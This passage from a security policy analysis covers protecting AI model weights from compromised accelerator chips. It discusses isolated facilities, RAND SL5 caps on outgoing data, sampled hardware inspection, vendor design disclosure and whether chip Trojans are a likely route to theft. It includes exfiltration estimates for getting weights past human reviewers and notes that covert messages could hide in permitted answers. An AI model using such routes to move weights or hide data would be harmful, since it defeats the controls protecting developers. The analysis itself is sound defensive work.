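If the accelerator might be compromised, the developer can also isolate the building that houses it. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in "Weight Enclaves", each within a single facility that has no internet connection and a hardware limit on outgoing data. Only tested and signed code could run there. Shielded racks would weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, because a compromised chip could otherwise broadcast a key through its electrical noise.

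Unlike any form of inspection, isolation works without anyone knowing whether a Trojan exists, where it is or who put it there. It is also the only approach here that both RAND and the Task Force treat as central.

Network isolation isn't perfect in practice. An expert told RAND that classified networks with no outside connection still had about 300 unintended communications a year. People can also carry data out. RAND would let up to 50 gigabytes a month leave an isolated SL5 network, after several people had approved each transfer. It also warns that a thief might need only a tenth of a model's size or less, since compressed or partial copies can still be useful. A tenth of the two-terabyte model is 200 gigabytes, which a spy could take out in four months by getting past the reviewers every time. The tighter 5% limit would stretch this to two years.

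The cap also does not protect integrity, because a Trojan could spoil a training run or shut down the cluster without sending any data outside.

Isolation is expensive. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale secure data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo wants the Pentagon or the Department of Energy to begin with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them from scratch. These sites could also house a model in an emergency if it turns out to be dangerous after training. Isolation would also be less convenient for developers. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training one model across several sites might become infeasible if large data transfers have to go by truck.

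### Samples and design files

Sampled inspection can support the other measures. Thiergart and colleagues recommend X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests before critical hardware enters service and periodically afterwards. These checks would catch crude changes, but finding a subtle Trojan still requires destroying accelerators. Destroying accelerators that have already failed in service would cost little, but it would reveal a Trojan only after it had been near the weights.

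Access to the vendor's design data would tell a developer more. A vendor is unlikely to disclose everything, but a buyer could ask for only the parts that matter most to the weights' security: the startup code, the key store and the circuits that control memory access. Nvidia, for example, could keep its arithmetic units secret. Outside reviewers could examine the disclosed parts at the vendor's offices, much as RAND's audit requirement implies.

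This would address the design stage, where Coleman's panel thought tampering most likely, and it would cover firmware better than any of the Pentagon's programs do. It wouldn't show whether the foundry made what the files describe. It also has to start early because, as Thiergart and colleagues stress, hardware security features take years to develop and buyers can't influence a design after it is finished.

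Governments could do some of this work once, on behalf of all developers. Nevo proposes lists of trusted suppliers, a map of the AI supply chain that includes shipping routes, and possibly a strategic reserve of critical components. A reserve would give inspectors time to examine samples before anyone needed the chips. But accelerators become outdated quickly, so it would mainly be useful for running models in an emergency.

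### Is the chip a likely route to the weights?

All this effort may defend against an unlikely attack. There appears to be no public case of a spy stealing model weights through a Trojan in a chip. Nevo writes that software vulnerabilities account for a major portion of data intrusions and that AI labs' code can run to billions of lines. Targeting people through phishing, extortion or espionage is also among the most common ways to get in. The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk but differed widely on supply-chain attacks.

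Bribing an engineer also seems more practical than altering a mask. A spy who alters a mask must wait at least several months for the chips to arrive, can't be sure that the target will use them, and then needs a way to get the weights or a key out. A bribed engineer could be quicker and can report whether the theft worked.

One exception, described by RAND, is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought and used to read dozens of countries' secrets for decades. The case shows that states will spend years compromising security hardware. But the two agencies controlled the vendor and did not need to hide changes from a factory, so the case supports checking designs and vendors more than it supports guarding wafers.

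People who worry about compromised chips reply that SL5 assumes the defender has already blocked easier attacks. RAND says that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. It also notes that a state can reuse existing tools, which makes a difficult attack easier than it looks. A Trojan in a popular accelerator could be used against every developer that buys the chip.

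RAND's requirement for eight independent security layers strengthens this reply. Each layer is supposed to hold even if all the others fail. If an accelerator's attestation, memory isolation, connection encryption and signature checks all depend on the same small block of circuitry, one Trojan in that block could defeat all four, so they should count as one layer.

The reply is only partly convincing, because a Trojan has few ways to deliver the weights once the other routes are closed, with no malware on the host, no corrupt insider and a hard limit on outgoing data. It could still hide messages in permitted answers, and drives that travel between sites could still have weak keys. Both problems are much narrower than trusting an entire accelerator, and a separate key chip would solve most of the second.

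Paying a laboratory to image compute dies would be a poor use of money for a developer whose engineers can still copy the weights. Isolation and limits on outgoing data would be a better use of it because they protect against insiders and malware as well as bad chips. Requests to chip vendors are more urgent than imaging, because the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and the accelerators they will use then are probably already in design.
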